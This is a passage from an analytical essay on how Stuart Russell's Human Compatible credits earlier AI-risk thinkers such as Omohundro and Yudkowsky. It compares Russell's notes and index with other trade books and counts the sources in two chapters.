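An author who wants to help newcomers will usually cite the version of an idea that is easiest to find and has the standard name. For most readers, Chapter 7 of *Superintelligence* is a better recommendation than a paper in the proceedings of a 2008 conference. Each citation also makes Bostrom's version a little better known, which gives the next author more reason to cite it. Gallow may simply have followed this habit when he credited Bostrom alone with the claim about instrumental goals.

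Writers also tend to cite blogs and unpublished reports less, because no editor or reviewer has checked them, their addresses change, and an idea may be spread over a dozen posts without a definitive version. *The Chicago Manual of Style*, which many American publishers follow, advised in its 2010 edition that authors commonly leave blog entries out of their bibliographies. This would reduce the credit anyone received for work published in these forms, as most of Yudkowsky's was.

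A preference for formal publications can't explain Yudkowsky's treatment in *Human Compatible*, because Russell cites informal work freely. His notes include Victoria Krakovna's blog post on machines that satisfy their stated goals in unexpected ways, Andrej Karpathy's post about competing with an image-recognition program, many preprints, and Omohundro's unpublished manuscript. He also cites two of Yudkowsky's institute reports, and he could have named their author in the main text as easily as he named Alexander.

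### Names take up space in a trade book

A specialist can write "(Omohundro 2008)" without saying who Omohundro is, but a book for general readers has to introduce unfamiliar names, and too many introductions make a page tiring. Russell, for example, has to explain that Oren Etzioni runs the Allen Institute for AI and is a noted researcher in machine learning and natural language. If he had introduced every source this way, chapter 6 would be much longer and its arguments harder to follow.

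Trade publishers tend to move sources to the back. Many books have no note numbers in the text. Their notes begin with a page number and a few words from the sentence they refer to, so readers don't know a note exists unless they look for it. Some books have a short list of recommended reading instead of a bibliography, and others have neither.

*Human Compatible* is more scholarly than that, since its notes are numbered and give full publication details. But it has no bibliography, and its index doesn't cover the notes, whoever Russell cites in them.

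The index covers the main text but not the notes. Stuart Armstrong's entry lists page 221, where the main text mentions him, but not page 313, where a note cites his article with Sandberg and Bostrom. The entry for the biologist Paul Berg lists page 182 but omits a note on page 312. Omohundro and Yudkowsky are missing for the same reason, so their absence from the index shows only that the main text doesn't name them.

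### Scientists whom Russell credits only in notes

Leslie Valiant, a Harvard computer scientist who won the Turing Award, is a good test of whether Russell reserved this treatment for people with weak credentials. In an appendix on machine learning, Russell explains that researchers can't guarantee that a program will learn a perfectly correct rule. They ask instead that its rule be "probably approximately correct". The phrase and the theory behind it come from Valiant. In symbols, the requirement is

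P(error ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ε is the largest error we are willing to accept and δ is the largest acceptable chance of doing worse than that. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. Russell uses Valiant's phrase on page 288 without naming him, cites his 1984 paper in a note on page 323, and gives him no index entry. Omohundro gets the same treatment for instrumental goals.

Hubert Dreyfus, Roger Penrose and John Searle also appear only in the notes. On page 149, Russell writes that AI researchers have had to fend off claims of impossibility from "philosophers" and "mathematicians", and that several philosophers have recently "exhumed" these claims. In the notes, he names Dreyfus and Penrose for the first statement and Searle and Luciano Floridi for the second. All four were well known, and Russell had no reason to fear that their names would make his book look disreputable.

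But he thinks these four are wrong, so by leaving them unnamed he may have been sparing them embarrassment. The better comparisons are people whose ideas he uses with approval:

- **Paul Samuelson**, a Nobel laureate in economics, proposed the discounted sum of rewards that Russell relies on in his own work. Russell says so in a note to chapter 2, but Samuelson has no index entry.
- **Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher**, researchers at the RAND Corporation, introduced the game that became the prisoner's dilemma. Russell credits them in another note to the same chapter, and neither has an index entry.
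- **Toby Ord**, an Oxford philosopher, pointed out that Russell's approach can accommodate people who hold different moral theories. Russell says in a note to chapter 9 that he is "indebted" to him for this.

The most revealing note is about the philosopher Laurie Paul. In chapter 9, Russell uses the durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, to show that people can be uncertain about their own preferences. He volunteers in the note that, after writing the chapter, he discovered Paul had used the durian for "exactly the same philosophical purpose". Without the note, a suspicious reader who found the same unusual fruit in the same argument in both books would probably have concluded that Russell had copied Paul.

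The note about Paul also makes his note on Yudkowsky look more ordinary. In both, he tells readers at the back of the book that someone else had already made his point. However, he says he learned about Paul's example afterwards, but doesn't say when he first read Yudkowsky's 2004 report.

There is at least one exception to this habit. In a note to chapter 3, Russell writes that a method for extracting facts from text "is due to" Sergey Brin, the same words he uses about Omohundro. But the index lists Brin for page 81, where Russell discusses the method. Brin co-founded Google, so readers would recognise his name and enjoy finding it there. Russell's choice of whom to name looks like an example of the Matthew effect.

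### A count of two chapters

Counting all the notes to chapters 5 and 6 is a fairer test than picking examples, because a determined reader could find examples to support either side. These chapters cover superintelligence and the debate about its risks, so they are the natural place to mention Yudkowsky, Omohundro and the institute.

The notes cite 39 different sources. When a note cites a journalist's report of someone's words, the speaker counts as the source. "Academics" are people with a career at a university or similar research institution. Isaac Asimov taught biochemistry, but he counts as a non-academic here because Russell cites him for a short story. David Hume also counts as a non-academic because he never obtained a university post. "Named" means the passage gives the name of the author, or of the magazine or report responsible.

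| | Named in the passage | Named only in the note | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| Others | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Total | 24 | 15 | 39 |

Russell leaves 57 percent of the academics unnamed in the text, but only 13 percent of the others. We would expect the opposite from an author guarding his reputation. The unnamed academics include Howard Gardner, the Harvard psychologist whose theory of multiple intelligences Russell describes on page 147 as "a staple of modern psychology". Even Bostrom goes unnamed on page 161, where Russell credits "the AI safety community" with discussing AIs that only answer questions.

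But the bottom row of the table shows that the two non-academics Russell doesn't name are Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, both from the Singularity Institute. A critic could say that Russell names every outsider except the ones who would embarrass him.

Whether Russell quotes someone is a better guide to whether he names them than their standing is. His main text quotes 22 of the 39 sources and names 21 of those. The exception is an international summit on gene editing, whose title he doesn't give. Of the 17 sources he doesn't quote there, he names only Hume, Ada Lovelace, and Robert Atkinson, the head of a think tank, whose argument he paraphrases. He names none of the twelve academics in this group. Omohundro is one of them, so leaving him unnamed is consistent with the rest of the two chapters.

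Habit explains why people whom Russell doesn't quote go unnamed, but not why he quoted some people and not others. In chapter 6 he is mostly answering critics, and it would be unfair to attack an opponent's argument without letting readers see it. Yudkowsky agrees with Russell about the danger, so he didn't belong in a list of mistaken objections. But Russell also left good lines from his own side in the notes. Muehlhauser's remark that Good's paragraph hit him like a train would have livened up page 143. Russell's choice of quotations could therefore still reflect a preference about whom to feature.

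The count has other weaknesses. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, the count treats Omohundro as an academic, although he had left his university long before. Moving him to the other group changes little, since Russell would then leave 12 of 22 academics and 3 of 17 others unnamed. The count also gives a passing reference to chimpanzee memory the same weight as a major intellectual debt, and it misses *Superintelligence*, which Russell quotes without a note. Most importantly, two people from the institute are too few to show how Russell treated its people in general.

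### Does the pattern hold in other books?

A smaller check of *Superintelligence* gives a similar result. Bostrom names Good, Moravec and Yudkowsky in the main text and quotes all three. He rebuilds Omohundro's argument in his own words but leaves Omohundro out of the main discussion. He puts Wiener's warning about misstated purposes in an endnote, although Wiener was a celebrated mathematician at MIT. If Bostrom had chosen whom to include in the text by their standing, he would have included Wiener before Yudkowsky.

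In the parts of *Life 3.0* that deal with the same ideas, Tegmark names Moravec and Good when he quotes them, and Yudkowsky when he borrows the term "friendly AI". He uses "singularity" without naming anyone. These few passages can't establish a rule for the whole book, but they suggest that Tegmark is more likely to name people when he quotes them or borrows a distinctive phrase than when he restates their argument in his own words.

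Omohundro was unlucky that his argument is so simple, because anyone can restate it with a new example instead of quoting him, as Russell did with the coffee robot. Bostrom quoted Yudkowsky's definition of extrapolated volition in full because it is hard to paraphrase.

Authors of trade books have some freedom in how they give credit. Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a 2020 trade book about threats to humanity's long-term future, has extensive endnotes and a full bibliography, so readers can look up a predecessor by name. Russell could have included a bibliography too.

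In *The Alignment Problem*, a history of efforts to make machines do what people intend, Brian Christian introduces Yudkowsky in the main text and quotes his account of extrapolated volition. Naming Yudkowsky evidently didn't prevent the book from being published. But Christian needed to name people because he was writing about researchers and their work. Russell was presenting his own argument, and could do that without saying who had made each part of it before him.

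### Where habit falls short

If a writer habitually moves names to the notes, the names should still appear there. But Russell's remark on page 2 about the "outsiders" who were worried by 2010 has no note. When he mentions unnamed "philosophers" and "mathematicians" on page 149, he supplies a note for each group. He also supplies one for the "international panel of leading scientists" who called for a moratorium on editing human embryos.

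Russell's best defence is that the opening of chapter 1 is a memoir. Its first four pages have only one note, for his textbook, and he gives no sources for his account of the conference in Iceland and the cinema in Boston. But the sentence about the outsiders is a claim about the history of the field, and it is the only place in those pages where he acknowledges that other people were worried before he was.

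Vinge's absence is hard to explain by the same habit, since Russell doesn't cite him even in the notes. A more plausible explanation is that writers tend to cite whoever said something first, and Good's paper covers what Russell needed for his account of the intelligence explosion.

A habit of leaving names out also doesn't explain why an author would add the wrong one. On page 144, Russell attached Bostrom's name to "hard takeoff", a phrase much older than Bostrom's book. Writing just "a hard takeoff" would have been shorter and correct. The Matthew effect makes this common kind of mistake easy to understand, since Bostrom had written the best-known book on the subject, but the attribution is still wrong.

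### Equal treatment with unequal effects

Even if Russell applied the same rule to everyone, it didn't affect everyone equally. Valiant's reputation didn't suffer when Russell left him off page 288, because he had a Turing Award and any student of machine learning would meet his name in a textbook. Samuelson's reputation was just as safe. But *Human Compatible* was one of the few books from which a general reader in 2019 might have learned that Omohundro and Yudkowsky had worked on the problem.

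The loss also grows as later writers use these books as sources. A journalist who takes the coffee robot from page 141 may credit Russell, with no reason to suspect that an earlier name is missing. A few authors with large audiences can thus get credit for a wider group's work without anyone intending it.

Russell could have prevented some of this with a few more words. He uses eleven words to introduce Kevin Kelly before rejecting Kelly's argument, and a shorter introduction would have been enough for Omohundro, whose argument he accepts.
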